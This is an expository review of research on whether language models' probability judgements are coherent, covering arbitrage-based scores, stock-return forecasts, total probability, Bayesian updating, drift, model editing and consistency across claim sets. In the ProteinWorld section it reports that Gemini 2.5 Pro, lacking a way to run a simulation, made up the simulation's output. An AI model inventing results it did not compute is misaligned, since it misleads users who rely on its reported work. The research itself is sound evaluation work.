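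Using distance makes the scores easy to read, but they don't reflect whether the probabilities involved are small. For a negation pair, the profit is always half the amount by which the total misses 1, so credences of 0.5 and 0.6 get the same score, 0.05, as credences of 0.89 and 0.01. The logarithmic measure is more useful when small probabilities matter, for instance when a doctor needs to know whether a risk is 1% or 11%.

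The other limitation is that the measure does not add separate errors together. When Andrews and Sarkar pooled questions about two stocks, without any questions linking them, the profit for the pool was the larger of the two separate profits. A model that made one mistake would score the same as a model that made a hundred mistakes of the same size on unrelated subjects. Paleka and colleagues add up the trader's profits across questions, so their total grows with the number of mistakes.

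### An example from stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar asked models about a stock's return on the next trading day. They measured the return in units of the standard deviation of the stock's daily returns over the previous 60 days, and divided the possible values into four ranges with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges can be combined to form 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "between −1 and 1" or "not below −1".

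In one set of answers, a model gave these probabilities for three of the events:

| Event | Stated probability | Bettor's stake | Nearest coherent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | +1/3 | 0.4111 |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | +1/3 | 0.3944 |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | −1/3 | 0.8056 |

The first two events cannot both happen, and the third happens exactly when one of them does. The third probability should therefore be 0.4000 + 0.3833 = 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167.

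A bettor buys a bet on each narrow range that pays a third of a unit if the return falls in that range. These bets cost 0.7833/3 = 0.2611 in total. The bettor also sells a bet on the wide range, with the same payout, for 0.8167/3 = 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a unit on one of the narrow ranges and pays out a third on the wide one. If it falls outside, none of the bets pay. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference of about 0.011.

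The last column shows the same number as a distance. Raising the first two probabilities and lowering the third, each by 0.0111, makes the first two sum to the third. None of the other 11 answers in the set needed a larger change.

### The case for a complete test

Andrews prefers this kind of test because, by de Finetti's theorem, a model passes if and only if some probability distribution fits its answers. If it passes, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent. A model that fails a test of selected rules is also incoherent, but one that passes may still be incoherent. Neither kind of test needs an answer key.

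The forecaster who always says 50% passed seven of the ten checks, but it would do badly on the 14 stock-return events, because four mutually exclusive ranges cannot each have a probability of 0.5. A bettor who staked a quarter of a unit against each range would collect 0.5 and pay out 0.25, for a guaranteed profit of 0.25.

The guarantee covers only the questions that the tester asked. Adding events to a set can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it. The profit against a model could be zero on 14 events and large when a fifteenth is added, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same events.

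Andrews also recommends keeping the model in one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it is not clear that a model's probabilities should agree across roles. That seems reasonable for a model asked to play a pessimist and then an optimist. A change of role is a weaker excuse for probabilities that disagree when the roles differ only in tone, since the user still wants to know about the same event. Andrews does count incoherence as a real violation when it comes from describing the same problem in different words.

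### Errors that resemble human ones

An early study, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), found that models' probabilities were incoherent in much the same way as people's. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models, all long since superseded, on 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. For each pair, Zhu and Griffiths asked for the probabilities of the single events and of several combinations of the two, then added and subtracted the answers in ways that would give zero if the answers were coherent.

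The results followed a pattern known from human subjects. When a formula added as many terms as it subtracted, as in cr(p) + cr(q) − cr(p and q) − cr(p or q), its average value was close to zero. The average was above zero when the formula added one more term than it subtracted, and about twice as far above zero when it added two more.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgement that assumes people estimate a probability by combining a few mental samples with a prior that favours middling values. For instance, someone might imagine eight cases and then add one extra yes and one no. On average, they would then state an underlying probability θ as 0.8θ + 0.1.

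Suppose a person's underlying probabilities are 0.3 for p, 0.2 for "q and not-p", and 0.5 for "p or q". These are coherent, because 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The person's stated probabilities are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, which are incoherent because the first two sum to 0.60, not 0.50. A negation test would miss this kind of incoherence, because the same person would give p and not-p probabilities of 0.34 and 0.66, which sum to 1.

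A pull towards one half does not explain the results for every model. It would make the probabilities of the two parts in the stock-return example sum to more than the probability of the whole, but they summed to less. Li and colleagues found the predicted excess in Jev, whose probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels summed to more than 1, but not in Qwen3.8-27B.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

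Andrews and Sarkar put their 14 questions to 15 models for 100 combinations of a stock and a date. Each model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name, and answered each question in a separate session. The mean arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This hundredfold spread was far wider than the spread in accuracy.

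On average, we could make GPT-OSS-120B's answers coherent by changing each by no more than about 0.2 percentage points. For Mistral Small 3.2, at least one answer would have to change by about 20 points, which is not much better than the 25 points for a forecaster who always says 50%.

Even the small profit against GPT-OSS-120B reflects real incoherence, because rounding and random variation explain little of it. The models gave their answers to four decimal places, and rounding at that level can produce a profit of at most 0.00005. In addition, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were the same in all five passes through the questions. Its incoherence varied across the 100 stock-days, with a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of them and at least 0.01 on only 6.

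The ranking may not hold for other topics, because all the questions concerned stock returns. Andrews and Sarkar also have not shown that it would stay the same if they asked the questions differently.

The method also works for events too distant to check. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years later, the mean profits were between 0.007 and 0.008. Nobody can score the accuracy of the ten-year forecasts until 2035.

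Incoherence rose when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Andrews and Sarkar asked the 14 questions about each of two stocks, then added 16 joint questions, such as how likely it is that stock A is in its lowest range and stock B in its highest. Adding the joint questions raised the mean profit by 0.0024.

Part of such a rise could come from asking more questions, because adding events can never lower the profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about stock A alone and four joint questions. In a linked set, the joint questions paired one range of stock A with every range of stock B, so their probabilities had to sum to the probability of that range of stock A. In a dispersed set, the joint questions were spread over different ranges of stock A, so no such sum applied. The mean profit for two stocks was 0.001 higher in the linked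 sets, and the difference was 0.002 in a similar comparison for two days.

A linked set adds one equation that the answers have to satisfy, and the models' answers often broke it, so the difference does not show that the models found linked questions harder. When someone uses a model to forecast several related things, such as the risks to different parts of an investment, the forecasts may look coherent for each part but not fit together.

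### Total probability over a hidden cause

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash tested conditional probabilities, which Andrews and Sarkar did not ask for, by asking seven models about events that depend on a hidden fact. In one item, several news sources, such as the fictional Vigoum Gazette, report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The model sees how often each source was right in the past, which is evidence of whether the source is careful but not proof.

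In separate sessions, the model gives its probability that the plant will close, its probabilities that the Gazette is careful and that it is careless, and its probability of closure in each of those cases. The correct answers are:

- closure: 0.307
- the Gazette is careful: 0.258
- the Gazette is careless: 0.742
- closure if the Gazette is careful: 0.114
- closure if the Gazette is careless: 0.374

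These figures satisfy the law of total probability, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. But Potash measures coherence by comparing the model's direct answer with the total implied by its other answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

Potash measures the gap in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If a model got the other four answers right but gave the plant a 35% chance of closing, the gap would be about 0.20. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, and fewer for very likely or unlikely events. Potash leaves out items whose correct probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, where models' answers could too easily be consistent with each other.

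Scientist AI, a design for safer AI proposed by the research organisation LawZero, includes a predictor that could answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations. The two answers should agree. This led Potash to ask whether ordinary models already give matching answers without special training.

| Model | Mean gap | Rewording noise | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
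|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 |

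GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with mean gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The difference between them was not statistically significant, but both were clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

A gap can arise because a model's answers shift with the wording or because its judgements are inconsistent. To distinguish these causes, Potash asked some items in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". If the gaps for one item are +0.3, 0 and −0.3, they average to zero and wording alone could explain them, but if they are +0.2, +0.3 and +0.4, they average 0.3, and rewording doesn't remove the gap.

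With only three wordings, even a coherent model's gaps will rarely average to exactly zero. Potash corrects for this by estimating the variance between wordings, σ², and subtracting the part of it that survives in an average of three:

(persistent gap)² = average over items of (mean gap for the item)² − σ²/3

Gemini and GLM had the same mean gap, but Gemini's persistent gap was 0.28 and GLM's was 0.11. Averaging answers over several wordings should therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence, but Gemini would stay inconsistent however often a user asked. This contrast is only suggestive because the two models' intervals overlap a good deal. The table also doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Sol has a larger persistent gap than Claude Opus 5.5. GPT's answers were less noisy, which makes a small gap easier to detect.

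The persistent gap also gives more weight to large errors than the mean gap does, so it can be larger. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exactly coherent on most items but far off on a few.

Gaps were small when the problem was a plain calculation. On artificial items about sources and faulty machines that stated every number, no model's mean gap exceeded 0.055. The largest gaps came from items that described the sources in words such as "almost always correct" and involved a claim that was true only if several smaller claims were all true. On these items, the mean gap was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. The same two models had gaps of only 0.11 and 0.08 when they had to diagnose a faulty machine from a verbal description, so verbal descriptions alone do not explain the large gaps.

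Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than the totals implied by its other answers, while Gemini's tended to be lower, so the models did not share a bias. If the same pull towards one half affected every model, their gaps on the same items should mostly have been in the same direction.

### Why longer reasoning did not help

The two most coherent models in *Latent Coherence* wrote the least reasoning before answering. DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote over 30 times as much and came third. This is weak evidence about how the length of reasoning affects coherence, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing items answered by one model is not much better, since a hard item can lead to both longer reasoning and a larger gap.

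Potash therefore compared the three wordings of the same item, which keeps the difficulty fixed. If longer reasoning improved coherence, the wording that led a model to reason more should have produced a smaller gap, but the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and none was distinguishable from zero.

This is probably because the model answers each question in a separate session. More reasoning may improve its estimate of whether the plant will close, but the model has no access to its answer about the Gazette, so it cannot adjust one answer to fit the other. The result also covers only natural differences in reasoning length while reasoning was switched on, so it does not contradict the finding that GPT-5.4 handled nested negations much better with reasoning than without.

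In one failure, DeepSeek V4-Pro had to estimate what share of 300 batteries would keep their capacity if all were charged slowly. The batteries came from two production lines, and technicians had charged some slowly and some quickly. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the rate among the batteries that had actually been charged slowly. That rate was too high because technicians had used slow charging more often on the older line, whose slow-charged batteries kept their capacity more often than the newer line's. DeepSeek gave the right rates for each line separately, and these imply the correct answer, 0.605. The coherence test revealed the mistake without an answer key, but identifying which of DeepSeek's answers was wrong required the true figure.

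### Success, failure and stronger evidence

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models how likely a plan was to succeed and, separately, how likely it was to fail. One scenario described a student who had attended most classes but found some topics less familiar. Fourteen models gave probabilities that added up to more than 100% on average, with GLM-4.7-flash the highest at 116.6%. GPT-5.4's total was 110%, the same as for the pair that sets Paleka and colleagues' threshold. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had totals below 100%, at 94.9% and 92.3%.

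Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic when its probabilities for success and failure add up to more than 100%, and pessimistic when they add up to less. These labels are misleading, because swapping the two answers would leave the total unchanged. The total is better evidence of incoherence than of optimism. For example, GPT-5.4-mini gave both success and failure average probabilities above 50%, which looks more like a tendency to give high numbers than like optimism.

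The incoherence disappeared for every model when the scenario stated the chance outright, such as a 25% acceptance rate. As in Potash's study, it arose when the models had to form their own judgement. Cho and Koshiyama also compared models before and after the training that follows the initial learning from text. This training lowered the totals in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised them in all four pairs of Llama models.

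For five models, Cho and Koshiyama also ran a conjunction test and a monotonicity test. The monotonicity test checks whether the probability keeps rising, or keeps falling, as the evidence gets stronger.

| Model | Conjunction errors | Reversals as evidence strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
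| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |

These figures are for English. In Japanese, Gemini's rate of reversals reached 47%. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training corrects errors in one-step comparisons more easily than it makes judgements consistent over a four-step series of evidence.

The two tests may also differ in how easy they are to pass. The probability that two things both happen is often far below the probability of either, so a model can be imprecise and still get the order right. The probabilities at neighbouring steps in a series of evidence may differ by only a few points, so a small fluctuation can reverse their order. The rates measure only how often the order was wrong and don't include the size of the error.

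The monotonicity test also depends on more than the laws of probability. Suppose a model gives a student a lower probability of passing after four hours of revision than after three. This breaks no axiom, because the two probabilities rest on different evidence, and someone might believe that the fourth hour only makes the student tired. The reversal is a fault only if more revision is better evidence of passing. That assumption is safe in most everyday scenarios, but it is a claim about the world of a kind that the rule for conjunctions does not need.

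## Testing how beliefs change with new evidence

A monotonicity test checks only whether a probability moves in the right direction as the evidence gets stronger. Conditionalization, the usual norm for changing credences over time, also fixes how far it should move. This is easiest to see with odds, the ratio of one credence to another. For rival hypotheses A and B and new evidence E,

new cr(A) / new cr(B) = [cr(E given A) / cr(E given B)] × [cr(A) / cr(B)]

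Conditionalization sets the new credence in A to the old cr(A and E) divided by the old cr(E), and the new credence in B to the old cr(B and E) divided by the same number. The old cr(E) therefore cancels in the ratio of the new credences.

Suppose a friend's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and we have credence 0.2 in Austen and 0.8 in Shakespeare, which gives odds of 1 to 4. The friend then mentions enjoying "social observers". We think an Austen fan would say this with probability 0.6 and a Shakespeare fan with probability 0.1. The remark is six times as likely from an Austen fan, so the odds become 6 to 4, and our credence in Austen rises to 0.6.

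### Editing a model's weights

Hofweber and colleagues doubt that this norm applies to present language models, because it is unclear what a model's evidence would be. People get evidence by observing the world or from what others tell them. A language model has no perception, and training it on comic books as well as text would not give it any, since the pictures are not properly connected to the world. Developers can change what a model believes by training it further or editing its weights, but the model is not then responding to reasons. On this view, an edited model should still be coherent, because the norms for beliefs held at a single time apply however the model acquired those beliefs.

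In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, the companion study mentioned earlier, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) tested how editing one of a model's beliefs affects its other beliefs. They trained a small model from scratch on 204 million tokens of text about an invented world, based on the public database Wikidata. In this world, some facts made others more likely. For example, where someone studied made certain occupations more likely. The researchers generated several statements about each fact, some of them false, so the text contradicted itself. For comparison, they calculated the credences of an ideal Bayesian who counted every sentence in the text as an observation.

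The model memorized over 90% of the 100,000 true facts, but its probabilities only loosely matched the incoherence of the text. Even before any edit, they differed from the Bayesian's probabilities by 0.23 to 0.24 on average.

The researchers then edited the model by training it briefly on a new sentence, and gave the Bayesian the same sentence as strong evidence. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. In the invented world, the new university made her more likely to be a politician than a Hollywood producer. The edited model learned the new university but did not revise her occupation. It also did not accept the sentence saying that the new claim "is true". Across all the edits that should have changed a related answer like this, the model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time, and its average error on those questions rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

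These failures do not show that the model weighed evidence badly. Its training text never changed, so nothing had taught it to revise a belief, and Hase and colleagues see little reason to expect a few more steps of next-token training to make it revise one rationally. They add that an edit could fail because a model cannot keep its beliefs consistent, or because its task is to imitate many authors who disagree. This model had only been pre-trained, so by Hofweber and colleagues' argument about truth as the standard for belief, it had no beliefs to revise.

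### Text in the context window as evidence

The context window is a better candidate for a model's evidence. Hofweber and colleagues count being told something as evidence for people, and a user's message is much like being told something. A tester can compare a model's answers with and without a piece of information in the prompt. Since the weights stay the same, this can even be treated as a test of beliefs held at a single time, which checks whether the model's credence in A given E fits its other credences. A model could then fail the test even if no norm applied to how its beliefs change over time.

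However, a model that reads E in a prompt learns only that someone wrote E. Hase and colleagues point out that users will ask public chatbots to accept falsehoods, and that a model may do better to doubt them. If a model's belief barely changes after it reads a claim, it may have updated correctly, because it has no reason to trust the source or because the text could be part of a story. Before calling a small update irrational, a tester has to know what the prompt gave the model reason to believe.

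### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested pre-trained models on the odds formula. They used ten categories, one of them novelists, and measured three probabilities in separate sessions, each after the same opening remarks:

- the prior, which is the probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is"
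- the likelihood, which is the probability of "social observers" after a sentence naming Austen as the favourite and the words "I prefer reading"
- the posterior, which is the probability of "Jane Austen" once the remark about social observers comes first

They did the same for Shakespeare. The expected update is the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods, and the observed update is the change in the log-odds. In the earlier example, both should be log 6, or about 1.79. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates over 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and opening remarks. The table compares a small and a large model from each family. The slope shows how much the observed update changes for each unit of expected update.

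| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 |

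Larger models were more coherent, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of a model's size. But every model updated too little on the evidence. The larger Qwen model's slope was 0.482, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 6 would multiply them by only about 2.4, raising a credence of 0.2 in Austen to 0.37 instead of 0.6. That model's odds also moved in the wrong direction about 24% of the time.

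The correlation coefficient alone would hide the under-updating, since a model that always updated exactly a tenth as much as it should would have a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues chose it over a measure of error because a model that had learned nothing could have no error. If it gave every token the same probability, its expected and observed updates would all be zero.

The small slopes are doubtful evidence of irrational updating. The likelihood comes from text that names the author before the evidence, and the posterior from text with the evidence first. People may not write these two kinds of text equally often, so a model could predict text perfectly and still violate the formula. Imran and colleagues suspect that the under-updating is related to the evidence phrases being much less probable than the names. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) avoids some of this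 difficulty by applying the coefficient to probabilities that models state, or that probes read from their activations, as the models observe an opponent's moves in a game.

### Drift without new evidence

Conditionalization also implies that thinkers should not expect their credences to drift in a particular direction. By our estimates, there is a 20% chance that the friend will mention social observers, which would raise our credence in Austen to 0.6. There is an 80% chance that the friend won't, which would lower it to 0.1. The average is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, which is our present credence. A series of credences is a martingale if its expected future value always equals its present value.

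*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates the test with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model reads the results and predicts how the next patient will do. It then makes up results for some of the other patients and predicts again. The made-up results contain no new information about the drug, so the second prediction, averaged over many sets of made-up results, should equal the first. The paper calls a systematic difference between the two an "introspective hallucination".

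Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three artificial tasks with simple, known statistics. The models' predictions did not drift systematically over short sequences, but in some settings they did over longer ones. They concluded that the models do not learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian would.

This kind of drift can be consistent with the laws of probability, because someone who expected later patients to do better could coherently predict a rising success rate. In the trial, however, it is a mistake because the order of the patients makes no difference. To call the drift irrational, a tester therefore has to show that the prompt made this clear and that the model did not treat the data as a series with a trend.

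In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B write a long list of answers to the same question, and recorded the probability of each option at every step. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They settled sooner when the prompt already contained a few answers the model had given in separate sessions.

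The researchers also trained the models to skip the drift. Writing p_k for a model's average probabilities for its k-th next answer, their consistency loss is

loss = average of H(p_later, p_earlier) over pairs of steps

where H, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Training treats the later probabilities as fixed and moves the earlier ones towards them. This greatly reduced the drift, but it had mixed effects on calibration. With five earlier answers in the prompt, Llama's average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.197 to 0.067 on a test of common sense and rose from 0.128 to 0.157 on a test of general knowledge. Kim and colleagues note that the method stabilizes beliefs whether or not they are true.

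The early drift may have little to do with belief. The prompt for Llama told it to draw each of 100 answers independently from its own probabilities. A model that did this perfectly would have the same probabilities at every step, so drift shows at least that Llama didn't follow the instruction. On the common-sense questions, the answer Llama favoured in these lists was right only 50% of the time when the prompt contained no earlier answers, compared with 78% when the researchers just asked the question. Llama seems to have treated writing a random-looking list as a different task from answering the question.

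### Updates with a known right answer

*From Prompts to Posteriors* leaves less room for interpretation. In one of its tests, ProteinWorld, the prompt describes invented proteins and gives each one's prior probability and its probability of producing each possible experimental result. The model reads some results and states its new probabilities, which the researchers compare with the exact answer.

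In one example with four equally likely proteins, a single result made one of them about 29 times as likely as its nearest rival, so the correct probabilities for the two were 0.967 and 0.033. Without step-by-step reasoning, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357, odds of less than 2 to 1. With reasoning, it got both numbers right. Across the study, all five models, when not using reasoning, gave the true protein a final probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal Bayesian choosing its own experiments would. The three models with a reasoning mode came close to the exact answers when they used it, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips.

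The failures without reasoning are the clearest cases of faulty updating in any of these studies. The prompt specifies the evidence and its strength, and Gemma solved the same problem with reasoning, so it probably had not misunderstood the question. It apparently could not do the calculation without writing out the steps.

A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula for the answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but it had no way to run one and made up the output. It assigned a probability of 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. When it could run code, it assigned that protein 0.266. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it assigned zero probability to two proteins whose correct probabilities were 0.162 and 0.261. This mistake is especially serious because later evidence multiplies the existing odds, so odds of zero can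 never rise.

ProteinWorld supplies every number, so it only tests whether a model can apply Bayes' rule. To test whether a model's own beliefs are consistent with each other, the researchers used a game of 20 Questions in which the model has to identify an animal. They asked the model how likely each answer would be for each animal, multiplied those probabilities together, and compared the result with the probabilities the model gave after seeing all the answers. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

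Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the answers are independent once we know the animal. But if a model is unsure whether that animal is nocturnal, its answers to "Is it nocturnal?" and "Does it sleep during the day?" are not independent. A model that avoids counting the same information twice would then correctly disagree with the benchmark.

Both tests take place within one conversation, where the researchers had found models' probabilities fairly coherent. In that setting, a bettor could construct a Dutch book against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3 of 30 scenarios and against Gemma in one. When each question had its own chat, a bettor could do so in over half of the scenarios in almost every comparison.

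### Beliefs that survive other beliefs

A model may be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but if it has not ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measure this difference in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They consider the other claims the model does not disbelieve, and define a belief's stability as the share of those claims that would leave the model's credence in the belief above a threshold if taken as given. They tested 12 open models on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words, using probes that classify a sentence as true, false or neither. To estimate a model's credence in a claim P given another claim x, they applied a probe to the sentence "Given x, P".

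They also checked whether the probabilities for P, for x and for the conditional sentence were coherent. At most 0.21% of pairs met all four of their constraints exactly, but the typical distance from coherence was small, at 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for definitions. Exact matches are rare partly because the constraints allow only a narrow range of values. In the logic they use, a conditional is neither true nor false when its first part is false. The probability of "neither" for the conditional must therefore be at least the probability that x is false, and can exceed it by no more than the probability that P is neither true nor false. If those two probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, the value must be between 0.02 and 0.03, and a slightly inaccurate probe would fall outside that range.

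Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs that a model held with similar confidence and challenged each belief three times, as a user who disagreed might. The less stable belief changed more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because the 95% interval for the difference lay entirely above zero in only 11 of them.

It can be rational for a model to change its belief when a user disagrees, because the disagreement can be evidence. A model that takes the user for an expert should change its belief more than one that takes the same words for mere insistence, and the challenges don't establish which interpretation is correct. Stability isn't good in itself either, since a false belief that no counterevidence could change would be extremely stable.

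## Claims that agree in pairs but not as a whole

Dies and colleagues checked coherence on two claims and one conditional at a time, and most of the tests described so far use groups about that small. Such tests can miss a conflict that appears only when more claims are considered together. Answers are locally consistent if they agree wherever a tester compares them, for instance in pairs. They are globally consistent if one possible state of affairs, or one probability distribution, fits all of them.

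### Three claims that cannot all be true

Take any three statements A, B and C, and suppose that a model accepts these claims about them:

1. Exactly one of A and B is true.
2. Exactly one of B and C is true.
3. Exactly one of A and C is true.

Any two of the claims can be true together. For example, claims 1 and 2 are both true if A and C are true and B is false. But all three can't be true, because claims 1 and 2 make A and C both the opposite of B, so A and C match and claim 3 is false. A tester who only compared the claims in pairs would miss this inconsistency.

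*Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (2010) discusses an older version with three closed boxes. Whichever two boxes a suitor opens, one is full and the other empty. No way of filling the three boxes in advance could guarantee this for every pair.

Suppose the model has credence 0.9 in each claim. Any two of the claims are logically independent, so any credences in just those two are coherent. But credences of 0.9 in all three are incoherent, because at most two of the claims can be true. If A, B and C have the same truth value, none of the claims is true. Otherwise one statement differs from the other two, and exactly two of the claims are true. A bettor who sells the model a one-unit bet on each claim therefore collects 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 and pays out at most 2. The guaranteed profit is 0.7 on a stake of 3, or about 0.23 per unit.

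The highest equal credence that avoids this loss is 2/3. Coherent credences in the three claims add up to the expected number of true claims, which cannot exceed 2. Credences of 2/3 are coherent because they result from giving each claim a probability of 1/3 of being the only false one. Lowering each credence from 0.9 to 2/3 changes it by about 0.23, the same as the profit per unit.

*Logical Bell Inequalities* (2012) proves a general rule for use in quantum physics. If N claims cannot all be true, coherent credences in them sum to at most N − 1. This is because at least one claim must be false, so the claims' probabilities of being false must sum to at least 1.

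The three credences can also conflict when most of them are low. If exactly one of A and B is true, C matches one of them and differs from the other, so exactly one of claims 2 and 3 is true. The credence in claim 1 therefore can't exceed the sum of the other two. Credences of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 break this rule, and a bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.1 per unit against them, even though every pair is coherent.

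### Conflicts of any size

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that for any N of at least 3, there is an inconsistent set of N(N − 1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent. In the proof, each of N things has one of N − 1 labels, and the set contains, for each pair of things, the claim that their labels differ. The claims can't all be true because there are fewer labels than things. The example above is the smallest case, with three things and the labels "true" and "false".

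With more claims, even checking groups much larger than pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose five meetings take place at the same time in a building with four rooms, and a model claims, for each of the ten pairs of meetings, that the two are in different rooms. Any nine of these claims can be true together, because the two meetings in the remaining pair can share a room, so only a check of all ten finds the conflict.

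The second construction by He and colleagues arranges claims in a ring. Each claim is that one yes-or-no fact has the same answer as the next or a different one, and the last claim leads back to the first fact. The set is consistent only if the number of "different" claims is even, since each one flips the answer and the flips must cancel out on returning to the first fact. Changing any single claim from "same" to "different" therefore changes whether the whole set is consistent. In an inconsistent ring, every claim is part of the conflict, so removing any one of them resolves it.

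The table applies the N − 1 rule to inconsistent rings of different sizes.

| Claims in the ring | Highest equal coherent credence | Profit per unit at credence 0.9 | Profit per unit at credence 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.233 | 0.323 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.190 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |

Conflicts among many claims are the hardest to find, but they also matter least to a thinker who leaves some room for error. Someone with credence 0.99 in each claim of a 100-claim ring is coherent, much like the author in the preface paradox, even though the claims can't all be true. A program that stores each of those claims as simply true is inconsistent.

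### A ladder of tests

We can arrange coherence tests on a ladder by how many claims they check together. Rung 2 checks every group of up to two claims, rung 3 every group of up to three, and so on up to the top rung, which checks the whole set. A model's score at each rung is the largest arbitrage profit that any single group allows. The negation test belongs on rung 2. The rule for "and" needs rung 3, because it relates two claims to their conjunction. Andrews and Sarkar tested 14 stock-return events at the top rung, checking all 14 together.

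Passing a rung rules out every conflict among that many claims or fewer, so a model that passes rung 3 also passes rung 2, but it can still fail rung 4. At credence 0.9, the three claims score zero on rung 2 and 0.233 on rung 3. The ten claims about meetings, held as full beliefs, pass the first nine rungs and fail the tenth. A model that fails one rung also fails every higher rung, because adding claims never lowers the arbitrage profit. Dragonevskiy proves a version of this for groups that match known rules of inference.

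Sometimes the structure of the questions means that checking small groups of answers is enough. Suppose a model says which of two events came first, for every pair in a list. Its answers fit a single timeline unless they contain a cycle, such as A before B, B before C, and C before A. If a longer cycle begins with A before B and B before C, consider how the model ordered A and C. If it put C before A, the three events form a cycle. If it put A before C, leaving out B gives a shorter cycle. Repeating this step always ends in a cycle of three, so checking every group of three events will detect any inconsistency in the model's ordering.

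Checking every group of three items can miss a cycle when some comparisons are missing. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, give an example with a cycle of four items. They score models by the share of randomly chosen groups of K items that contain no cycle, and note that the score typically falls as K grows. Part of this fall would occur even if the answers were random. A model that flipped a coin for each comparison would avoid a cycle in 6 of the 8 possible outcomes for three items, but in only 120 of 1,024 for five. Scores for different group sizes therefore need different baselines.

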